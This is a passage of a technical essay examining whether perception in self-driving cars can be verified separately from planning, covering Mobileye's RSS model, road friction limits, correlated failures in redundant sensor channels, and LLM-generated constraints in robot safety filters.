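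They also let the safety layer use some learned outputs, which safety standards normally prohibit. Their example is lane detection, which could help the safety layer judge whether an obstacle is in the car's path. They set out conditions under which this preserves the original guarantee. The simplest case is a learned function that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on its output. This independence concerns how data flows through the software, so lane and obstacle detection may still use the same sensors, and bad weather could affect both.

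The proof that the final command is safe needs three assumptions. The safety check must never approve an unsafe action, the car must start in a state from which a safe action will always be available, and the safety layer must operate within its stated limits. The third assumption still concerns perception, but it is narrower than "perception is correct" because it covers only one lidar and one conventional algorithm, for obstacles above a known height.

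## Can perception be tested apart from driving decisions?

Every version of the guarantee needs evidence about perception, even one that assumes only that a single lidar never misses an obstacle above a certain height. Mobileye plans to gather most of that evidence from recordings, so that engineers can change the planner without testing perception again. This works only if a perception error counts as an error whatever the car does next, and if the car's driving has little effect on what its sensors encounter.

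### What counts as an error

Mobileye holds that perception has a clear ground truth, so the sensing state can be tested by comparing it with the road. But Mobileye counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash, and whether an error does so also depends on how fast the car is going and how hard it brakes, both of which the driving policy decides.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its detector misses a stationary vehicle until it is 50 m away. With the response time of the worked example, the car needs 65.4 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so it crashes. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 37.8 m. If a more cautious planner had already slowed the car to 15 m/s, it would stop within 39.8 m even at 4 m/s². The same detector error therefore leads to a crash only in the first case. Even if "inevitably" means that the hardest braking would have come too late, the outcome would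 still depend on the speed the planner had chosen.

Engineers could instead count every difference between the sensing state and the road. That count would not depend on the planner, but it would reveal little about safety. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that typical error scores give the same penalty for missing a nearby pedestrian stepping into the road as for missing a distant object. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes current scores for object detection and tracking on the same grounds, and proposes grading each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

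RSS offers a simpler test, which requires its formula and parameters but not the planner. Engineers can apply the formula to both the true scene and the perceived one, and count a safety-critical miss whenever only the true scene is dangerous. However, the formula includes the recorded car's speed and its gap to the car ahead, so the result applies only to the speeds and gaps that the recorded drivers chose.

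Werling and colleagues at BMW account for the planner by measuring each sensor's errors separately and feeding them into a model of how the car responds. In their example, something partly blocks the lane, and each of three sensors produces a signal to brake at a certain distance from it. The car acts on the middle of the three distances, keeps moving at the same speed while it reacts, and then brakes at 7 m/s². A car that is travelling at 60 km/h, reacts in half a second and gets the signal at 20 m has 11.7 m left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h.

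Another model converts the collision speed into a probability of injury, and a simulation repeats the whole calculation 100,000 times with randomly drawn errors. With the example's made-up inputs, the injury rate came to about one per million hours, roughly ten times the permitted total. When the planner changes, engineers can rerun the simulation with the same sensor data, which keeps most of the practical benefit that Mobileye wants from separate testing. But they need a model of the driving as well as the sensor data to determine which errors are failures.

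### Testing on other people's driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think recordings of human drivers can be used to test perception in a car that drives differently. They consider the difference minor and expect data augmentation to make up for it.

Researchers have mostly studied this question for planners, or for networks that handle all of the driving. They compare open-loop tests with closed-loop tests, where the software's output moves the car and so affects the next scene. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models that predicted a human driver's steering about equally well. In a simulator, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The model that crashed had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

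Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems tested both ways and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the systems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For seven systems, the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path had a correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop driving. The sign is negative because a smaller distance is better. A newer score, which checks a planned path for collisions, road departures and progress, reached 0.90 for eight systems.

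That is a strong result for a small sample, but there were exceptions. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came third in the open-loop ranking and fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which the closed-loop test penalised as slow driving. The collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop measure. But all eight systems had nearly perfect collision scores, and the closed-loop measure also rewarded progress, so the low correlation does not show that open-loop tests are poor at predicting crashes.

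Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found a weaker correlation between error on recordings and driving performance in simulation than earlier studies had reported. Giving more weight to errors in scenes where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13 per cent. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest error on recordings also drove worst, but for two better models, the rankings by error and by driving performance did not match as closely.

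Mobileye also holds that engineers cannot test a planner on recordings, so none of this contradicts its position. But two explanations for the mismatch apply to perception too. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the mismatch to a change in what the car observes once it drives itself. Aich and colleagues add that recordings of human drivers are almost entirely uneventful, so an average over them can hide poor performance in the rare dangerous moments.

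The most direct evidence on perception is older and favours Mobileye. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained 16 lidar-based detectors and connected each to the same planner in the CARLA simulator. Every car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. Average precision, the standard detection score, correlated at 0.90 with the number of collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation to 0.96. Computing the scores took about four minutes, whereas driving the routes took three days for each detector.

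Schreier and colleagues also tried two scores that measured how far a detector's errors changed the planner's intended path. If how much an error matters depends on the planner, these scores should have predicted collisions best, but the better one reached only 0.77. This may be because the scores averaged the change over every moment of a route, including the many moments when it did not matter.

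However, the study did not test Mobileye's assumption about data. The researchers computed the detection scores on logs of each car's own driving, so the scores included any effect of that driving on what the sensors recorded. The cars also received the lanes and traffic lights directly from the simulator. A correlation across 16 detectors shows which ones are better, but it doesn't show whether any of them fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

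At such low failure rates, even a small change in the mix of scenes can matter. Suppose that a subsystem has a safety-critical miss once in 100,000 hours of ordinary driving, but once in 1,000 hours when the car is close behind a van that blocks its view. If human drivers spend 0.1 per cent of their time in that position and a new planner spends 1 per cent, the subsystem's overall rate rises from 1.1 to 2.0 misses per 100,000 hours. If ghosts follow the same pattern, the bound for Mobileye's three-way vote rises from 0.7 to 2.4 errors per billion hours, above the target of one, even if the subsystems fail independently.

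Engineers who know how much time the new planner spends in each kind of scene can give the van scenes more weight. But 100,000 hours of human driving would contain only 100 hours of them, too few to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours. Augmentation could multiply those scenes, but engineers would then have to show that a detector responds to altered footage as it would to real footage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise much the same objection to testing planners in simulators. It would be better to run one detector on recordings of both human driving and the planner's driving, and compare its rates of safety-critical misses.

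### Ice, slopes and brakes

The sensing state lists lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, but the safe distance also depends on how hard each car can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what a car would need to know to get that distance right. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, and Intel funded the research as part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS. The paper's criticisms carry extra weight because Intel had an interest in the model's success.

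They confirm the safe-distance formula for common situations, then work through the physics it leaves out. Tyres can exert a force of at most μ times the force pressing the car onto the road, where μ (mu) is the coefficient of friction. On a flat road, this limits braking to μg, where g is 9.8 m/s². On a downhill slope at angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards, so the limit becomes:

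g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

With a friction coefficient of 0.1, as on slippery ice, a car on a flat road can brake at about 1 m/s². On a 10 per cent downhill gradient, gravity cancels that braking and the car cannot slow down.

Turning also uses some of the tyres' friction. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, and a car takes a bend of 80 m radius at 20 m/s, turning requires 5 m/s². Because the turning and braking forces act at right angles, about 6.2 m/s² remains for braking. A banked road can raise or lower that figure. Worn tyres, wet brakes and overheating also reduce a car's braking, while the car in front may have better brakes or tyres than expected for its model.

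Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. If the follower is on ice and the car ahead is on a good surface, the safe distance is more than half a kilometre. The RSS formula gives a gap of that size when the follower can brake at only about 0.67 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 9.8 m/s². If the follower could brake at 7 m/s², 31 m would be enough.

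Conditions can also change once braking has begun. In the worked example, the rear car's gap is correct for the road it is on when the emergency begins, and it slows from 21 m/s at 4 m/s². Suppose that after 30 m its tyres reach a patch of ice that the front car's tyres missed. It is still travelling at 14.2 m/s, and if it can now brake at only 1 m/s², it needs another 100 m to stop instead of 25 m.

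Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula can allow a collision partway through braking when the rear car is faster and can brake harder. Suppose response time is zero, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. Their stopping distances differ by only 6.25 m, but the rear car gains 12.5 m on the front car before their speeds match, so any gap under 12.5 m leads to a crash. The paper adds a term to the formula for such cases. A car therefore has to determine which of the two vehicles can brake harder, or keep a gap that is safe either way.

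In some situations no following distance is certain to be enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The car in front slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides back and hits the car that had been following at a generous distance. They also point out that a run of sensor readings can be badly wrong by chance. Taking more readings makes this less likely, but a car in an emergency may not have time to take enough.

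If cars planned for the worst case everywhere, they would have to stay a kilometre apart even on a summer's day. The paper therefore divides driving conditions into many small regions, called micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers set limits for each region and use RSS to prove safety within them. The car then has to determine which region it is in. It can use prior expectations, for instance by assuming that a bridge is icy in near-freezing weather, or that a child is following a ball that rolls into the street.

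Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem to be only "shuffling uncertainty around". They prefer it to putting probability distributions through the RSS equations, which they think could lose much of the benefit of a proof. The proof holds if the car has chosen the right region, which makes the remaining question clearer. But choosing the region is a perception task, and a car that mistakes ice for a wet road will rely on a proof that doesn't cover ice.

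This task is difficult to test on recordings. People watching the footage can agree that there is a car ahead, but they cannot see how much grip each tyre has. The data may not show it either, unless the recorded car braked hard at that spot. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could occasionally brake to check how well its brakes work. In that case, perception depends on an action the planner has to take, so engineers would have to test the two together or fit recording vehicles with instruments that measure grip.

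### Metres and lanes

Position seems easier to check than grip, but an error of a few metres can lead to the wrong driving decision. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead, a 5 m error can place the vehicle at the roadside instead of in the car's own lane, so the car carries on when it should brake.

A stricter limit in metres would not solve this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that affordable sensors cannot locate a vehicle 150 m away to within 10 cm. Such sensors can be accurate to within 10 per cent, or 15 m, which is good enough for the distance ahead, but a sideways error of that size would span several lanes.

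The paper's remedy is to measure position relative to the lane. Engineers draw a curve along the lane's centre and find the point on it nearest to the vehicle. The vehicle's forward position is the distance along the curve to that point, and its sideways position is its distance from the curve divided by the lane's width. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a sideways error of 5 m is 1.4 lane widths, large enough to fail any sensible test. The same error along the lane is still about 3 per cent of the distance and makes little difference. A camera suits this measurement because it captures the vehicle and the lane markings in one image.

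Suppose that a perception error, measured in lane units, changes the planner's score for any action by at most L times the size of the error. The paper also proves that perception then passes the "probably approximately correct" test if the error stays within ε/L with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any planner that meets the condition, so engineers would not need to repeat the test after adjusting a planner, as long as it still met the condition.

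This is the paper's best argument that perception and planning can be tested separately, but the result concerns the quality of everyday driving rather than the prevention of crashes. It also depends on L being fairly small. A vehicle parked half a metre outside the lane calls for a very different response from one half a metre inside it, so a planner's scores may change steeply at the line. That makes L large, and the planner can then tolerate only small perception errors. Perception must also locate the lane itself correctly. If it draws the lane one lane too far to the left, every vehicle's position relative to it will be wrong.

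Measuring position in lane units makes the test depend less on any particular planner, because it captures information that planners in general need. Position relative to the lane matters because cars drive in lanes. Engineers using the same detector for a delivery robot on a pavement would need a different measure.

### Driving without a sensing state

All these tests require perception to produce a description that engineers can compare with the road. An end-to-end driving system is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor data into a path or commands for the steering, throttle and brakes, and it may produce no such description. Its internal calculations may represent the car ahead without listing that car's speed or lane. In that case, there is no description to which the condition that perception must be correct can apply.

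Comparing the network's path with a human driver's is a poor test of perception. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple network received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road. It still matched the best systems on a widely used open-loop benchmark, so a good score was not evidence that a system could perceive its surroundings.

Open-loop tests may work better for a company that sticks with one design. Wang and colleagues also cite research by Waymo in which larger networks of a single design, trained on more data, had lower open-loop errors, and closed-loop failures fell predictably with those errors. The relationship did not hold across different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.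 That is sensible for comparing systems, but demonstrating a very low crash rate for the whole car would still require the enormous test mileage that Mobileye wanted to avoid.

Mobileye keeps the modules separate partly for regulatory reasons. It wants regulators to set the acceptable risk, and RSS lets them do so because its assumptions are explicit parameters. An end-to-end network has no such parameters to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that systems developed purely from data are opaque, and that if a self-driving car kills someone, people need to know why. With an end-to-end network, investigators may have only the images and the resulting path, with no log of the sensing state to check.

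The 2017 paper also argues that the value of small driving commands is hard to learn. Suppose a car on an empty road has to change lanes for an exit 200 m ahead, and its planner makes a decision every tenth of a second. Starting to steer now is hardly better than starting a tenth of a second later, so a learning system gets very little information from comparing the two. Mobileye's planner instead chooses among about 10,000 manoeuvres that a driving instructor might describe, such as following a particular car two seconds behind. These manoeuvres refer to lanes and individual vehicles, so the planner needs a sensing state.

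Research systems have since shown that end-to-end learning is more practical than this argument suggests. The best system in Wang and colleagues' collection completed about 71 per cent of its short simulated routes without an infraction. That is a good result for a learned driver, but it is not evidence about failures as rare as one in millions of hours. The arguments about regulation and investigation have held up better because they do not depend on how well the network drives.

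An end-to-end network can still work with RSS if separate code blocks any command that breaks the rules, as Manheim proposed. That checker would need its own perception system to build a sensing state, so the guarantee would depend on the checker's perception rather than the network's. Engineers could test the checker's perception on recordings, though they would face the same difficulties with data, grip and lanes. On the road, the scenes it encountered would still depend on how the network drove.

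## Can redundant perception channels be counted as independent?

Mobileye argues that a three-way vote among perception subsystems can reach one critical error in a billion hours. Its argument uses the bound 6cp² for the vote, where p is an upper bound on each subsystem's error rate and c limits how far the subsystems' failures depart from independence. Engineers can measure p, but Mobileye supports its claim that c is small by reasoning about how the sensors work.

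### How much dependence the target allows

The bound leaves little room for subsystems to fail together. If p is one error in 100,000 hours, the system meets the target only while c is below about 1.7. That means that once one subsystem has failed, the chance that another fails in the same hour must be no higher than about one in 60,000.

Testing also leaves some doubt about p. If each subsystem runs for 100,000 hours without a critical error, this establishes only with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁵, because a subsystem with that error rate would still have a 5 per cent chance of running that long without one. Even with c = 1, the bound is then 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than five times the target. Longer tests would close this gap, but they would have to be longer still if c were above 1.

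Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are also unclear about whether the test should count hours or examples. They ask for 10⁵ hours of driving data in their introduction, but for 10⁵ "examples" where they derive the bound. Their planner makes ten decisions a second. If an example is one frame at that rate, 10⁵ examples take less than three hours to record. An error rate of 10⁻⁵ per frame would then allow about 2 × 10⁻⁵ critical errors an hour, more than 20,000 times the target. Hours are the more sensible reading, since the target is an hourly rate and an error in a single frame would rarely cause a crash.

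The choice of unit changes c as well. Suppose two subsystems each make one critical error in 100,000 hours, each error lasts a second, and both are wrong during the same second once in ten billion hours. If errors are counted by the hour, the subsystems fail together as often as independent ones would, so c is 1. If errors are counted by the frame, c is 3,600, because two one-second errors are much less likely to overlap by chance than to fall within the same hour. A developer who publishes a value for c therefore has to state the unit.

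Confirming c directly would take longer than testing the whole system. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, both subsystems in a given pair miss the same danger once in ten billion hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that each pair's rate is low enough for the target, engineers would need about 18 billion hours without a joint failure. They could count joint failures across all pairs and stop after three billion hours, but that would be testing the whole system directly, which the vote was meant to avoid.

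Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, reach the same conclusion for two neural networks. Even if the networks' errors are unrelated, proving this precisely enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system. Butler and Finelli had already made a similar argument at NASA about separately written programs, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom.

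### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Butler and Finelli had in mind programs produced by N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions in parallel and accepts the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where redundancy works well because parts wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, so the benefit depends on whether different programmers make different mistakes.

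Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson accepted each program once it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

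Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were correct in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

Some pairs failed together much more often than others. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 that chance would produce. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, which came from a different university, failed on every one of those tests. Chance would produce 0.3 joint failures for that pair, so its c is over 1,000.

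Voting still helped. We can calculate from the published counts how every group of three programs would have performed. A single program failed on average 700 times per million tests. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed together about 37 times per million tests, a rate 19 times lower. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about once per million tests.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Students wrote the programs separately, but some misunderstood the geometry in the same way. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of the points was zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a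 straight line.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. They claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused those critics of describing it inaccurately.

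Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can now write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. If one model writes them all, they might share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Why independent developers fail on the same inputs

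Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a mathematical explanation for such shared failures. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the ordinary failure rate. Two programs written separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ². This average equals p² plus the variance of θ, which gives:

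c = 1 + Var(θ)/p²

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, c is greater than 1, even though the programmers never communicated.

The formula gives large values for c when applied to driving. Suppose two subsystems each fail once in 100,000 hours, but only when a low sun shines on a wet road, which happens in one hour out of a thousand. During those hours, each subsystem has a one-in-100 chance of failing. Both therefore fail in one such hour out of 10,000, or once in ten million hours overall, and c is 1,000. If each subsystem is equally likely to fail in any hard hour and never fails otherwise, c is 1 divided by the share of driving that is hard. Hard conditions would have to make up at least 60 per cent of all driving to keep c below 1.7.

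This example assumes that the same conditions are hard for both subsystems. Mobileye argues that cameras and radars have trouble in different conditions, and the mathematics supports the principle. If each sensor has its own θ, joint failures depend on how often both values are high at once. If the conditions that are hard for the camera never occurred at the same time as those that are hard for the radar, the two sensors would never fail together and c would be zero.

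But even a small overlap can cause the system to miss the target. Suppose the camera and the radar each have one hard hour in a thousand, and one-tenth of the camera's hard hours are also hard for the radar. Then c is 100. For c to be below 1.7, at most about one in 600 of the camera's hard hours could also be hard for the radar. Evidence that radar generally copes with bad light does not show that the overlap is this small.

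### Evidence from learned models

Perception software learns from examples. Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks make different mistakes. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or sort tiny photographs into ten categories, then calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors. The correlation is 1 if both networks are always wrong on the same images and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

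| What the two networks shared | Correlation on letters | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, design and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Design and method of setting initial weights | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Training the networks on different data made their errors less correlated, but changing their design or initial weights made almost no difference. The two most different networks each misread about 10 per cent of the letters. Both were wrong on about 6.5 per cent of the letters, six times the share expected if their errors were independent.

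The correlation also depended on how confident the networks were. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. The errors of the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the least uncertain, where if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of those images may have been mislabeled. If the labels were correct, the pattern is worrying for cars, because a car can slow down when its perception is uncertain but has no reason to when both channels are confident.

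Training networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation between their errors to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. In a toy version of using different sensors, up to five networks were given different two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits. This worked better, but it still did not reduce the correlation enough to save as much testing as independent subsystems would.

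For rare errors, the correlation is approximately (c − 1)p. With p at 10⁻⁵, a correlation of 0.01 means that c is about 1,000, and meeting the target requires a correlation of no more than about seven in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that, in their most favourable case, testing perception directly requires 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems reduces this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them raises it to 37 billion.

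The correlations of about 0.6 do not transfer directly to a car, because the networks saw the same kind of image and made errors thousands of times more often than a driving system could be allowed to. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to cameras, lidars and radars. But the experiments show that training networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

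### Evidence from sensors

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017), by a group at the Technical University of Munich working with Audi, models a majority vote among three identical car lidars or radars. Each sensor takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds and makes one safety-relevant error in ten million hours. If the errors are independent, the system makes about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ errors an hour. A correlation of 10⁻⁵ makes the rate about seven million times higher, at 3 × 10⁻¹². At that correlation, when one sensor is wrong, each of the others has roughly a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong at the same moment.

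That rate is still far below Mobileye's target, so a small correlation does not make redundancy useless. Berk and colleagues calculate how long each sensor would need to be tested to show that the whole system makes no more than one error in ten million hours:

| Correlation between sensors | Test time for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 (always fail together) | 19.2 million hours |

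These figures assume that no errors occur during the test. Nobody would trust a car's perception after a single week of testing, so the 40-hour figure shows how heavily a safety case can depend on the assumption of independence. A 5,900-hour test would still save a huge amount of testing if engineers knew the correlation. Berk and colleagues chose the correlations for their model instead of measuring them, and they expect that showing a correlation to be low would take more testing than the sensors themselves need.

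Later work by the group used real sensors. Labelling road data by hand is slow, so the researchers tried to estimate each sensor's reliability by comparing it with the others, which would let them use data from ordinary cars. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested this on an area that five sensors could all observe. The estimates had the same order of magnitude as reliabilities calculated from labelled data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to recordings from Waymo. The researchers could get close estimates, but the results changed with the chosen settings.

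These studies set out to estimate how reliable each sensor is, but c depends on how often two sensors fail together. Comparing sensors with each other is a poor way to measure joint failures, because if every sensor misses a pedestrian, no disagreement reveals the error. Knight and Leveson made the same objection to earlier software experiments, which had treated an answer as correct whenever two programs agreed on it.

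### The case for redundancy without full independence

Mobileye has a stronger case than the student programs suggest. All 27 programs received the same data, while a camera and a radar receive different signals. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from a camera without affecting radar, so using both removes a cause of joint failure that separate programming could not remove.

This defence assumes that the remaining shared causes are negligible. Two channels with different sensors may still use the same map, be trained on data labelled by the same people, or lack training examples of the same unusual object. A single event can also make both sensors fail in different ways. In the San Francisco crash, the Cruise car's lidar and its camera software missed the woman for different reasons, but her position under the car caused both failures.

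Mobileye can also point out that redundancy helps even when c is well above 1. Two independent channels that each fail once in 7,000 hours would roughly meet the fleet target of 50 million hours. If c were 10, they would fail together once in 4.9 million hours, which misses the target but is 700 times better than one channel.

More reliable subsystems can also tolerate more dependence. The next table applies the bound for the three-way vote to the target of one error in a billion hours. The test times give 95 per cent confidence in p if no errors occur during the test.

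| Highest error rate of each subsystem | Largest c that meets the target | Test time for each subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 1.7 | 300,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 170 | 3 million hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 17,000 | 30 million hours |

Even 30 million hours is a hundredth of the three billion a direct test would take. A developer with a large fleet could therefore collect much more data on each subsystem and accept a much looser limit on c.

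This argument is weakened because c may rise as the subsystems improve. Suppose two subsystems each make ten critical errors in a million hours. Nine are random, and the tenth involves an object that neither has learned to recognise, so both make it. If engineers eliminate the random errors, p falls tenfold, but the subsystems still fail together once in a million hours, so c rises from about 10,000 to a million. Knight and Leveson suggested that something similar might have happened in their experiment, because compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

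Engineers could also study minor errors, which are frequent enough to count. They could record how often the camera and radar-lidar channels both lose track of a vehicle for a tenth of a second, or both misplace it by a metre, and use the results to estimate how often both would make a critical error at the same time. This could produce useful evidence within weeks, and it would show which conditions cause errors in both channels.

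The estimate is valid only if critical errors have the same causes as minor ones. Brief losses of tracking may come mostly from electronic noise that affects each sensor separately, while a critical error may come from an object that neither channel can recognise. The experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest caution because the correlation was much higher for confident errors than for uncertain ones. An estimate based only on the uncertain errors would have greatly understated how often confident ones coincided.

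### What a developer would have to publish

To support a reliability figure calculated by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities, a developer would first need to define a failure precisely, and in the same way for every channel. The developer should specify how long an error has to last, whether false alarms count, and whether two failures are joint if they happen in the same hour, second or frame. The developer could then publish each channel's software version, along with its error count and hours tested, broken down by weather, light and type of road.

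The most important figures would be those on joint failures, from drives on which all channels ran together. Checking them requires a record of what was on the road, made independently of the channels under test. Kryda and colleagues used human labels and a high-resolution lidar for this. A reference lidar is a good check on a camera, but it may miss the same dark or transparent objects as the car's own lidar, so human labels or another kind of instrument would have to cover those cases.

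Ordinary driving will not produce enough critical failures to test whether the subsystems meet the target. At one error per million hours in each subsystem, the target allows a chance of about one in 6,000 that another subsystem fails when the first does. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require about 18,000 failures of the first subsystem without a joint failure, or about 18 billion hours of driving. Engineers would have to provoke failures instead, for example by searching for scenes in which the camera fails and testing the radar-lidar channel on the same scenes. They would also need to show how common such scenes are in normal traffic, because a deliberately difficult test does not reflect the usual mix of conditions.

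A developer should also disclose what the channels share, including maps, training data, labels, suppliers, power and calibration. If only one channel can perform a task, as may be true of reading traffic lights, the developer has no second error rate to multiply. A developer that extrapolates from minor errors could publish its prediction of joint failures, then compare it with the next year's driving. A wrong prediction would expose a flaw in the method before the developer relied on it, although a correct prediction for moderately serious errors would not prove that the extrapolation holds for critical ones.

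If a developer publishes only a separate error rate for each subsystem, outsiders can still calculate an upper limit on the whole system's error rate without assuming that the subsystems fail independently. A three-way vote is wrong only when at least two subsystems are wrong, so the system's miss rate can be at most 1.5 times the highest subsystem miss rate. If each subsystem misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, the system could miss one as often as once in about 67,000 hours.

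## What carries over to robot filters with learned constraints

A car that follows RSS stays safe by keeping enough distance from things it might hit. A robot in a kitchen or hospital can do damage without hitting anything, for instance by carrying a cup of water over a laptop. To prevent this, its safety filter needs semantic constraints, which depend on what things are or mean. Engineers can't write them all in advance because they don't know what the robot will encounter. Some researchers therefore get the constraints from a large language model (LLM) or a vision-language model (VLM), which also takes images. A conventional filter then enforces the constraints.

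### From a scene to a corrected command

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built such a filter for a robot arm. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup of water across a table with a laptop on it. The system works in five steps:

1. Software labels the scene. It divides 50 to 200 colour and depth images into objects, combines the views into a cloud of 3D points for each object, and gives each one the best-matching name from a list of categories.
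2. An LLM turns the labels into rules. For each object on the table, it judges which of 12 spatial relationships with the cup would be unsafe, such as "above" or "under", and whether the arm should be cautious nearby. It also judges whether the cup has to stay upright. Here the rules are to keep the cup from going above the laptop, to be cautious near the laptop, and to keep the cup upright.
3. Software turns the rules into forbidden regions. It copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits smooth shapes around both sets of points, which closes off the air above the laptop.
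4. Each region becomes a barrier function h, with everything outside the region counting as safe.
5. The filter corrects the commands. Forty-five times a second, it replaces the operator's command with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition for every region. It applies similar conditions to collisions and the limits of the joints.

Cautious mode lowers the limit on how quickly h may fall. In one demonstration, the arm could reduce h by at most h² per second in normal mode and a quarter of that in cautious mode. At h = 0.4, these limits were 0.16 and 0.04 per second.

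The rule about staying upright is weaker. A strict limit on rotation might leave the filter with no permitted command, so Brunke and colleagues penalise rotation instead. The penalty reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75 per cent, but the proof doesn't rule out the cup tipping.

The proof has the same form as the RSS theorem. If the arm starts in the safe set it was given and moves as the model predicts, it stays in that set. The first three steps determine the set, and the proof doesn't cover them. If the software labels the laptop as a tray, or the LLM doesn't flag holding water above a laptop as dangerous, the forbidden region is never created and the filter lets the arm move the cup over the laptop, which is a safety-critical miss in RSS terms.

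People steered the arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. Brunke and colleagues measured how much of the time the arm broke a constraint. Three of the combinations gave these results:

| Objects on the table | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
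| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in any of its 40 runs, though the researchers counted only violations of the constraints that their own system had generated. This result shows that the last two steps worked, but it could not reveal a hazard that the LLM had overlooked.

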